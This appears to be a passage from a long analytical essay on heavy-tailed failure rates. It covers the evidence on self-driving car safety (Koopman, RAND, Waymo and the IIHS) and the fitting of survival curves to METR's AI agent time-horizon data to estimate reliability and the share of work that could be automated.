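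There could be a huge number of hazards because situations combine. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on the general problem, points out that fixing one rare problem doesn't fix the others, and that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, as it does with the ingredients in Jones's recipes. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign.

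Most combinations are harmless, though. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) counts a rare combination as an edge case only if it needs special design work. An icy road with low sun and heavy traffic isn't an edge case if the car already handles it. The number of hazards therefore depends on both the car and the road, and a car that generalises well has fewer. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his 2018 slide, and the figure of 100,000 hazards in the example is illustrative.

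The table's assumptions about repairs are also optimistic. As an example of retraining that may not work, Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* article about a school district that tried and failed to help train driverless cars to stop for school buses, which are a common sight on the road.

### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Developers also have to show that a car is safe enough. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles of driving this would take. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so human driving was about 99.9999989% reliable per mile.

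If a driverless car has exactly this reliability, its chance of covering n miles without a death is R^n. A clean record is convincing only if a car no better than a human driver would be unlikely to achieve it. For a confidence level C of 95%, that chance must be no more than 5%. Setting R^n equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

Here ln(0.05) is about −3.0 and ln(R) is about −1.09 × 10^(−8), so n is 275 million miles. As a shortcut, the required distance is about three divided by the failure rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

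This is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 580 million. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars really were 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating it. By the same formula, cars with half the human death rate would need only about 1.1 billion miles.

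This calculation doesn't depend on the number of different hazards. A billion miles would reveal only 1% of Koopman's 100,000 hazards, but it would include about a thousand surprises, which is plenty for estimating their overall rate. Testing can therefore measure how safe a car is even when a heavy tail makes it hard to find and fix the car's problems, as long as the car and the roads stay the same.

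Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that every software update or change in the environment potentially invalidates the miles driven before it, and that the death rate for human drivers varies so much with circumstances that it is hard to determine. Koopman, Kane and Black also question the assumption that failures are independent. Every car in a fleet has the same software defects, and a blizzard or Halloween costumes can cause errors in many of them on the same day.

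Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove the fatality rates of driverless cars by test driving them before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) likewise warned that it might not be possible to gauge safety accurately until many driverless cars were on the road. Much of the evidence therefore has to come from cars already in public use.

### The cost of each extra nine

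Andrej Karpathy, who led the team behind Tesla's self-driving software until 2022, described the same difficulty in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one "nine" of reliability. Karpathy said that each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work, and he estimated that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his roughly five years there.

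If each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work W, as in Karpathy's rule, the failure rate after work w is proportional to 10^(−w/W). This is an exponential survival function with a mean of about 0.43W, so the rule implies a tail, measured in work, exactly on the boundary between light and heavy. With a heavy tail, each nine would eventually take more work than the last.

If we measure effort in test miles instead, each further nine of reliability in the Zipf case above takes 100 times as many miles. The failure rate can fall exponentially with work and as a power law with miles, with α = 0.5, if engineers get far more out of each unit of work as they go on. Larger fleets, better simulators or software that generalises better could make this possible.

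Sceptics often cite Karpathy's rule, but it is more optimistic than Koopman's argument, because it implies that progress won't slow if the amount of work per year stays constant. Even so, at two or three nines every five years, five more nines would take 8 to 12 years. Counting failures per trip instead of per mile changes the number of nines, but not the work needed for the next one. The rule is one engineer's impression, and Karpathy gave no data from which to estimate a tail.

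### What happened to self-driving cars

Forecasts of full autonomy were badly wrong. In 2015 Chris Urmson, then head of Google's self-driving car project, said in a TED talk that his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence in four and a half years. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the following year. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of its own study, no car can yet drive itself under all conditions. The table above would lead a reader to expect missed deadlines like these, but they don't prove that a heavy tail caused the delay.

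Sceptical forecasts were vaguer. Koopman told Congress that the technology would easily need 5 years, or perhaps 25, to mature (*Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023).

Driverless cars have since made considerable progress within restricted areas. Waymo, which began as Google's project in 2009, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2022. By July 2026, it offered rides to anyone with its app in more than ten cities. An unofficial estimate on the website Live in the Future suggests a fleet of about 4,000 cars. Waymo's fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, enough to cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about 16 months.

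Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with police records of human driving in five metropolitan areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

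The comparison depends on Waymo's choices about the benchmark. The benchmark leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, and raises the human injury figure because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that last adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Benchmarks also differ between cities, from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's overall rate would still be 66% lower than the Phoenix benchmark, which is the lowest of the five.

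The evidence on the worst crashes is thinner. A 95% reduction that amounts to 55 fewer crashes implies about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo's total of just under 275 million miles doesn't settle Kalra and Paddock's question, because the crash category combines deaths with serious injuries, and a single death would raise the required distance by more than half. Their benchmark also covers every kind of American road. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' criticism that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

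The IIHS study is independent of Waymo. Its researchers began with crash reports that self-driving car companies sent to the federal regulator from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, 22% met that standard, and 64 of these involved driverless Waymo cars.

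Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher, based on a small sample. The study relies on the researchers' judgement about each crash and on mileage that Waymo supplied voluntarily. No other company provided its mileage, so the result applies only to Waymo.

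### How cars became safer without seeing everything

Waymo's record is strong evidence, at least in its chosen cities, against a simple version of the heavy-tail argument, in which rare situations will keep cars from driving safely without a person inside. Koopman's original claim, in his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), was narrower. He warned that a heavy tail could defeat a simplistic process of driving, failing and fixing, and added that cars would need to handle novelty well and recognise when they were facing a surprise.

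Human drivers manage without having seen every hazard. Waymo equates its 270 million miles with over 300 human lifetimes of driving, which is less than a million miles per lifetime. Almost nobody will meet a given hazard that occurs once in 100 billion miles. Yet Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so that hazard occurs about 30 times a year, almost always to someone who has never met it. Most people slow down and work out what to do. The frequency of situations can therefore have a heavy tail even if unfamiliar situations rarely lead to a crash.

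Koopman's calculation assumes that every hazard needs its own repair, so it wouldn't apply to a car that could recognise unfamiliar situations and respond safely. If the car did this in 90% of such situations, the distance between unsafe surprises would rise from 1 million to 10 million miles. The improvement would be the same for 100 hazards as for 100,000, and engineers wouldn't need to identify any of them. Edwin Olson, the head of the self-driving company May Mobility, makes a similar argument in Tech Brew (2026). He says that trying to collect every edge case doesn't work, and that a new human driver can reason through unfamiliar situations after a few hours of lessons.

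People currently do part of that reasoning. When a robotaxi can't determine what to do, it can request help from a remote assistant. Koopman regards this as the industry's tacit admission that it can't train cars for every rare event. He notes that remote help works only if the car detects that it needs help, and that machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant then needs enough time and information to make the right decision.

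A few remote assistants can serve many cars as long as requests are spread out. If each car needs two minutes of help per hour, one assistant can serve at most 30 cars. If all 30 need help at once, the last one waits about an hour. Surprises that affect many cars at once can therefore overwhelm a system that easily handles the average number of requests. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* discusses such a case, a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that stalled hundreds of Waymo cars. A stalled car is much less dangerous than a crash, but it can block an ambulance, and crash statistics don't include it.

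Restricting the service area removes other hazards. A car that never leaves a mapped part of Phoenix doesn't need to handle a snowed-in mountain pass. Expansion into new areas is therefore a fairer test of the argument than a good record in one place. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in an earlier update covering about 170 million miles, and the same reduction at 271 million. Growth has therefore not made the cars noticeably less safe, but this figure is weak evidence of how quickly the company is eliminating surprises. Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and the totals don't separate those that Waymo's car caused from those in which another driver ran into it.

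More driving will also produce more strange incidents even if the rate stays the same. At 4 million miles a week, a hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles turns up about twice a year. A fleet 100 times larger would encounter it about four times a week. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) concludes that companies can't ignore the risk that rare hazards still pose after deployment, and points to the UL 4600 safety standard, which requires companies to keep monitoring and reducing that risk.

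Heavy tails help explain why many years passed between a convincing demonstration of self-driving cars and a public service, and why that service began in a few mapped cities with people on call. These measures partly got around the problem of rare situations, and the resulting product is useful and apparently safer. It is still unclear whether the cars can do without the maps and remote help. Koopman thinks handling enough of the tail is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

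### Which claims about AI this affects

The argument matters most for claims that AI will soon do a whole job without supervision. A system that handles 99% of cases correctly and processes 10,000 a day makes 100 mistakes a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake does and whether anyone can catch it in time. An average benchmark score doesn't measure either of these. Even a perfect score on a few hundred cases can't show that failures are rarer than about 1 in 100, by the same rule of three that gave 275 million miles.

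However, a system can have a large economic effect without being fully autonomous. If it reliably identifies the 1% of cases it can't handle and passes them to people, who take as long over each as before, it removes 99% of the original work. If it can't identify those cases, people have to check everything, and the saving may be small. Two systems with the same error rate can therefore have very different effects on employment.

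Rare failures matter little to claims about the best results AI has produced, such as a proof, a faster algorithm or a better training method, if those results are easy to test. They are therefore a weaker objection to forecasts of rapid progress in AI research than to forecasts of driverless cars everywhere, since a laboratory can discard a bad experiment and lose only the compute and time it used. Long research projects still require many steps in a row to go right, which is why an agent's 99% time horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon.

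## How success rates fall on long tasks

An agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the shape of that curve determines how much shorter its 99% time horizon is than its 50% horizon. It also determines the agent's chance of completing tasks far beyond the 50% horizon. Researchers have fitted several curves to METR's data. These curves give nearly the same success rates for tasks close to the 50% horizon but very different ones for much shorter and much longer tasks.

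Each curve can be treated as a survival function, S(t). An agent that completes a task that takes a human t minutes has got through all of that work without a fatal mistake, so S(t) is its success rate on tasks of that length.

### Three curves with the same 50% horizon

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate, which Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed for AI agents. If a task consists of many steps in a row, and each step has the same independent chance of ending the attempt, success falls exponentially with length. With a 50% horizon of h,

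S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The horizon is then a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task has a 25% chance of completing one twice as long. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the half-life is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. A gain of less than one percentage point on single steps can therefore multiply the horizon by ten. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this point to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is.

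Hamilton (2026), in the blog post *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change along the way:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ).

With κ = 1 this is Ord's curve again, and with κ below 1 the hazard rate falls.

METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by a fixed amount s:

ln(S/(1 − S)) = −s·log₂(t/h).

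Reversing the sign and taking exponentials gives the odds of failure, (1 − S)/S = (t/h)^(s/ln 2). Solving for S then gives

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^α), with α = s/ln 2.

Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. When t is much larger than h, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and S(t) is close to (h/t)^α, so METR's curve has a power-law tail with index α. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives the average slope on its original tasks as roughly 0.6. Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and α is 0.6/0.693, or about 0.87. If the curve held at every length, an index below 1 would make the average length an agent survives infinite. That is a good reason not to trust the curve far beyond METR's longest tasks, which take under 30 hours.

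The table compares the curves for agents with the same 50% horizon, which is 10 hours in the last two rows. All the figures come from the formulas, not from measurements. The last column uses the κ that Hamilton estimated for humans.

| | Exponential | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, α = 0.87 | Weibull, κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at a tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 88% | 74% |
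| Success at twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 35% | 41% |
| Success at 10 times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 12% | 20% |
| Success at 100 times the horizon | 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 59,000 | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 2 hours | 28 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 3 minutes | 0.4 seconds |

Every curve passes through 50% at the horizon, so the cumulative hazard up to that point is always ln 2, or about 0.69. With a constant hazard rate, the first tenth of the way to the horizon contributes a tenth of this total. That share rises to a quarter with κ = 0.6 and to 43% with κ = 0.37. An agent with a falling hazard rate faces more of its risk early, so it is less reliable on short tasks, but its risk grows more slowly as tasks get longer.

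At a fixed 50% horizon, a heavier tail helps users who want an agent to occasionally complete a very long project and can check the result, but it hurts users who need short tasks done correctly 99% of the time.

### Hamilton's reanalysis and Ord's change of mind

Ord offered the constant hazard rate as a default for others to test. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which was within the margin of error. Human results already departed from the prediction. Humans completed about half of METR's tasks at a length of 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard rate would give them a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

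In January 2026 Hamilton fitted both a Weibull and a logistic curve to each model's results. He compared them using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, and checked his estimates with a hierarchical Bayesian model. The Weibull shape parameter, κ, was below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the most capable ones, and about 0.37 for humans. With the human value of κ, people with a horizon of 1.5 hours would complete 22% of 12-hour tasks, in line with METR's human data.

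More capable models had lower hazard rates, but Hamilton found no correlation between κ and model size. These estimates suggest that progress has come from lowering the hazard rate by a similar factor at every task length, and that the difference in κ between AI agents and humans remains. Hamilton warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the weaker models fail almost immediately and their results therefore contain little information about κ.

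The comparison didn't clearly favour either curve. The criterion favoured the Weibull for seven AI models and the logistic for seven, and the hierarchical model slightly favoured the logistic. This is expected because with κ = 0.6 and α = 0.87 the two curves have almost the same slope where the success rate is 50%. Only results from very short or very long tasks could show which curve fits better.

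In a March research note, METR (2026) tested the curves further by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and predicting the results on the omitted family. The Weibull and the usual logistic again predicted about equally well. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all the models predicted better than either, which suggests that much of the apparent difference in slope between models is noise.

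Ord changed his mind in February 2026. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* stresses that κ was significantly below 1 for every model, and describes the AI values as clustered around 0.6. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a Weibull curve includes the exponential as a special case and so always fits at least as well. Ord was puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a very long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. A κ close to the human value would explain this, but the model's estimated κ was similar to that of other AI agents. The slopes of individual models are noisy, so the result may not need a special explanation.

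### Horizons at high reliability

The choice of curve matters most for work that demands high reliability. Ord reports that the Weibull puts the 99% horizon at one twentieth of the log-logistic value. With the typical parameters in the table, the two curves differ by a factor of only about 6 at 99% and about 19 at 99.9%. The ratio therefore depends heavily on the fit and the threshold. Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

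METR does not publish 99% horizons. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, but its current suite has 228 in total. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be allowed to be broken or wrongly scored. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. Hamilton thinks telling the two curves apart at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

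The uncertainty is smaller in calendar time. As Ord points out in the web version of his half-life paper (2025), lowering the hazard rate by the same factor at every length stretches all the horizons by that factor. If progress continues this way, the 99% horizon follows the 50% horizon with a fixed delay of about 6 doublings for the exponential, 8 for the log-logistic and 10 for the Weibull with κ = 0.6. At four months per doubling, that is 2.0, 2.6 or 3.4 years.

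METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. On that assumption, the Weibull distribution implies that reliable agents will arrive a little over a year later than they would under a constant hazard rate. The delay would be much longer if horizons grew slowly, and the 99% horizon might never catch up if new models improved mainly on long tasks but kept failing on a few short ones.

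### Why the hazard rate seems to fall

Error correction is one explanation for a κ below 1. An agent that notices its mistakes can recover from them, and one that understands a task well enough to finish the first part may be unlikely to fail later. Hamilton suggests that humans have a lower κ because they correct errors better. If so, training agents to recover from mistakes could improve their results on long tasks by more than a benchmark of shorter tasks would show.

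Direct experiments do not support a simple version of this explanation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* describes tests in which researchers gave language models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so the models only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy per step fell as the number of steps grew. Models were also more likely to make a mistake when the text they were given included their earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but letting models reason before answering reduced it. The hazard rate therefore rose during these tasks, though following a ready-made plan is much simpler than most software projects.

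A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling hazard rate without any error correction, as in the batch of light bulbs. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate on every task, but its half-life is 10 hours on easy tasks and 1 hour on hard ones. With equal numbers of each, its overall success rate is 50% at a length of 2.6 hours. At 26 hours it is still 8%, almost entirely because of the easy tasks. A single constant hazard rate with the same 50% horizon would give 0.1%. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

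METR's results fit this explanation well. On most tasks near its 50% horizon, for example, GPT-5 either succeeded on every attempt or failed on every attempt. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a broader count. When a model attempted a task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

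Zhao also proves that any log-logistic curve with α of 1 or less can come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. METR's average α is 0.87. The same curve could also come from tasks on which the hazard rate rises. When Zhao simulated tasks of mixed difficulty, each with a constant hazard rate, a Weibull fit to the results gave a κ of 0.53, lower than Ord's typical value for AI agents. A κ below 1 for METR's whole set of tasks is therefore no evidence that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

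### What repeated attempts reveal

Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the hazard rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a 2-hour task requires surviving the same total hazard as succeeding once at a 4-hour task of equal difficulty. The chance that both attempts succeed should therefore equal the success rate on tasks twice as long. This holds however much difficulty varies between tasks, provided it varies in the same way at both lengths.

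If the hazard within a task instead follows a Weibull distribution with shape κ, the equivalent task is 2^(1/κ) times as long. This factor is more than 2 if the hazard rate falls as the task goes on and less than 2 if it rises.

Zhao applied this method to two releases of METR's data. For models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, the median estimates imply factors of about 1.4 in the newer release and 1.3 in the older one, which both suggest a rising hazard rate. No confidence interval in the main analyses contained only values that imply a falling rate. For the five most capable models in the older release, every interval contained only values that imply a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only attempts from different batches, which are less likely to share a technical fault.

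The newer data gave a weaker result. Only three of the five models with enough attempts in different batches showed a clear rise. When Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed people doing, and excluded those whose length an expert had estimated, none of the ten most capable models showed a clear rise.

Zhao also cites a calculation by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on four attempts out of four is about 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. With a constant hazard rate on every task, it would be four times shorter.

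These estimates depend on assumptions that cannot be confirmed with METR's data, especially that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. They also don't directly show that agents become more error-prone as they work. METR never gives agents the same task at several lengths, so the results could instead mean that difficulty for AI rises more than proportionally with the time humans need. Zhao proposes testing agents repeatedly on shorter and longer versions of the same task.

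The cause of the heavy tail matters little for predicting an agent's average success over many 100-hour tasks, if the mix of difficulty stays the same, but it matters more for a single project. If the tail comes from mixed difficulty, the agent will complete some very long tasks repeatedly and fail others almost every time, so retrying a failed task may not help. Good progress in the first few hours would suggest that the task is one of the easy ones.

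### How far the curve depends on short tasks

The measurements may also make the tail look heavier than it is. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few unexpected failures there have a large effect on the fit and make the curve flatter. Since METR has no very long tasks to constrain the other end, the flatter curve also reaches 50% at a longer task length.

METR showed that results on short tasks can affect a model's estimated 50% horizon, using Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours. In a copy of the data, it changed every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success and left the results on longer tasks unchanged. Although this could only add successes, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, while the 80% horizon rose from about 1 hour 10 minutes to over 2 hours. By the log-logistic formula, α rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9, which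 lowers the predicted success rate at ten times the 50% horizon from about 20% to 11%.

Errors in the recorded task lengths also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times a task's true length, and that 80% of the expert estimates it uses for other tasks are within a factor of four. Some tasks are therefore longer or shorter than recorded, which makes success appear to depend less on length than it really does.

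To estimate how noise in the task lengths affects the horizons, METR added more noise, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to about 7 hours 40 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon by 9%, which implies an α of about 0.77. METR considers the correction very uncertain and could not rule out a reduction in the 50% horizon of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

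The forum post *How to game the METR plot* objects more broadly that the relation between task length and success looks convincing only for tasks that take people less than a minute, and that METR's original suite had just 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours, the range in which the best models were improving in 2025. A commenter repeated METR's analysis without the shortest set of tasks and found that the average success rate fell by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of length instead of 7.2, so the relation did not depend on those tasks. However, task length then explained only about 51% of the variation between tasks, down from 83%. A METR researcher replied that one should expect this drop with any real trend after removing part of its range.

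METR also found that leaving out the shortest set changed its horizons by less than 10%, so the objection is mostly wrong about tasks of under a minute. But the Opus 4.6 experiment shows that failures on easy tasks in general can strongly affect the horizon of a model near the limit of the suite.

A single slope may also be a poor description of how success falls with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a flexible curve in place of METR's straight line. Difficulty for AI hardly rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose steadily with the logarithm of length outside that range. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line averages the flat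 stretch with the steeper parts on either side, so it probably understates how quickly success falls on long tasks. Together with the noise in task lengths and the failures on easy tasks, this suggests that the tail is lighter than METR's average α of 0.87 implies.

Small errors in slope have enormous effects on comparisons between two tails far outside the data. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* estimates the task length beyond which a model becomes less reliable than the people METR hired, by finding where their fitted curves cross. For GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours, the curves crossed at about 4.5 hours. For Claude Opus 4.5, they crossed at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If better-motivated people did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, that crossing point would fall to 36 minutes. The post warns against taking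 the larger number literally. The two curves have almost the same slope, so a small change in either can move their crossing point by many orders of magnitude.

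## How much work lies in very long tasks

Even with an exact time horizon, a forecaster needs to know how working hours divide between short and long tasks to estimate how much human work a model could take over. A 16-hour horizon covers nearly all the work of someone whose tasks take an hour each, but far less of the work of someone who spends months on a single system. If very long tasks take up many of the hours, each doubling of the horizon adds less to the share of work automated, and automating the last few per cent takes many doublings.

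### How fast the horizon is growing

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the measurement after enlarging its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The doubling time for the whole period stayed the same, partly because METR reused its old results for pre-2023 models, but recent growth looked faster.

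| Period | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The difference comes mostly from the tasks. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the trend line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 steeper. METR concludes that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. The confidence interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days.

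Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people seem to affect the growth rate less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in these estimates, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the doubling time could also change.

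### From a longer horizon to a smaller share of human work

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, converts horizon growth into automation. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, assumes that a model can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. He also assumes that hours of work have a Pareto tail over task length. If R(h) is the share of working hours in tasks longer than h, then above some length h₀

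R(h) = R(h₀)·(h₀/h)^α.

Doubling the horizon h multiplies the remaining work R by 2^(−α). Each doubling therefore automates the same fraction of the remaining work, 1 − 2^(−α), however long the horizon already is.

Very long tasks can make up a small share of all tasks but a large share of the total hours. Of the 96 METR tasks in Tadepalli's sample, only 15 take people more than four hours, but they account for 74% of the total hours. A model that could do every task of up to four hours and none longer would complete 84% of the tasks but only 26% of the hours of work.

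Those 96 are the tasks whose length METR measured by timing people, except for a set of very short ones that Tadepalli left out. None takes longer than 18.5 hours. He estimated α at 1.31 by applying the Hill estimator to the 15 tasks above four hours, weighting each by its length. With a one-hour threshold he got 0.52, which he used as the bottom of his range. The top, 1.87, comes from a METR study in which 16 experienced open-source developers recorded their times on 246 real programming issues, 21 of which took more than four hours.

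Cutting the remaining work to 1% of its starting level takes log₂(100)/α, or 6.64/α, doublings. The table shows the result for each value of α.

| α | Remaining work automated per doubling | Doublings needed | Growth in the horizon | Years at 131 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.87 | 73% | 3.6 | 12 times | 1.3 |
| 1.31 | 60% | 5.1 | 34 times | 1.8 |
| 0.52 | 30% | 12.8 | 7,000 times | 4.6 |

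Suppose the horizon starts at 16 hours, the longest that METR considered reliable on its revised suite. With α = 1.31, it would have to reach about 540 hours, or three months of full-time work. With α = 0.52, it would have to pass 110,000 hours, longer than a working lifetime. No one person does a task that long, so a tail this heavy must either end before that length or consist of work that only teams do.

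### What fifteen tasks can show about the tail

The measured lengths stop at 18.5 hours largely because METR did not time people on longer tasks. The revised suite contains 31 tasks that should take people eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Tadepalli dropped the estimates. Some of the other long tasks come from a set with an eight-hour limit. The developer study's organisers similarly asked for issues that would take at most two hours. Both samples therefore lack the tasks that would reveal a heavy tail.

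In METR's sample, 74% of the hours are in tasks longer than four hours and 37% are in tasks longer than eight. Doubling task length from four to eight hours therefore covers half of the remaining work, which corresponds to an α of 1. The remaining share then falls to zero at 18.5 hours because the sample has no longer tasks. This abrupt end is part of the reason the fitted α is as high as 1.31.

Counting tasks gives another check on the estimate. If the number of tasks longer than T falls as T^(−a), the total hours in those tasks fall only as T^(−(a−1)), because each longer task also takes more hours. An α estimated from hours should therefore be one lower than an exponent estimated from the number of tasks. When Tadepalli counts the 15 tasks equally, he gets 1.74, which would imply an α of 0.74 for hours instead of 1.31.

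Small samples help explain the discrepancy, because they usually miss the few very long tasks that contain much of the work. Fifteen values spaced evenly through a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.74 give a length-weighted estimate of 1.08, when the correct value is 0.74. The lower figure, 0.74, is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.45. At α = 0.74, each doubling would automate 40% of the remaining work, and reducing that work a hundredfold would take nine doublings, or 3.2 years.

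Tadepalli also checked his estimate against GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 professional tasks from 44 occupations. The task writers reported how long each task takes in real life. A quarter of the tasks take more than eight hours, and the longest takes 605. These figures give an index of 1.34, but Tadepalli warns that this is not directly comparable with his 1.31, because the GDPval figure counts tasks. If the same power law holds throughout the tail, it corresponds to an α of 0.34 for hours. Each doubling would then automate only 21% of the remaining work, and cutting that work a hundredfold would take about 20 doublings, or seven years. This check is fragile too, because the 75th percentile and the longest task are enough to reproduce the 1.34.

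The tail may not be a power law. Tadepalli's estimate of α rises with the threshold, from 0.52 at one hour to 0.73 at two and 1.31 at four. In a true Pareto tail, it would stay roughly constant. The rise could come from long tasks missing from the data, or from a lognormal distribution, in which case the last part of automation would go faster than under a power law.

Suppose working hours follow a lognormal distribution over task length, with half of the hours in tasks longer than four hours and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the natural logarithm of task length.

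| Horizon rises to | Share of hours remaining | Remaining work automated by this doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 32% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 18% | 45% |
| 32 hours | 8% | 53% |
| 64 hours | 3% | 61% |
| 128 hours | 1% | 68% |

A forecaster who saw only the first doubling and assumed a Pareto tail would estimate an α of 0.63. Under that tail, going from 50% of the hours to 1% would take nine doublings instead of five, or 3.2 years instead of 1.8. Too few long tasks have been measured to rule out either curve.

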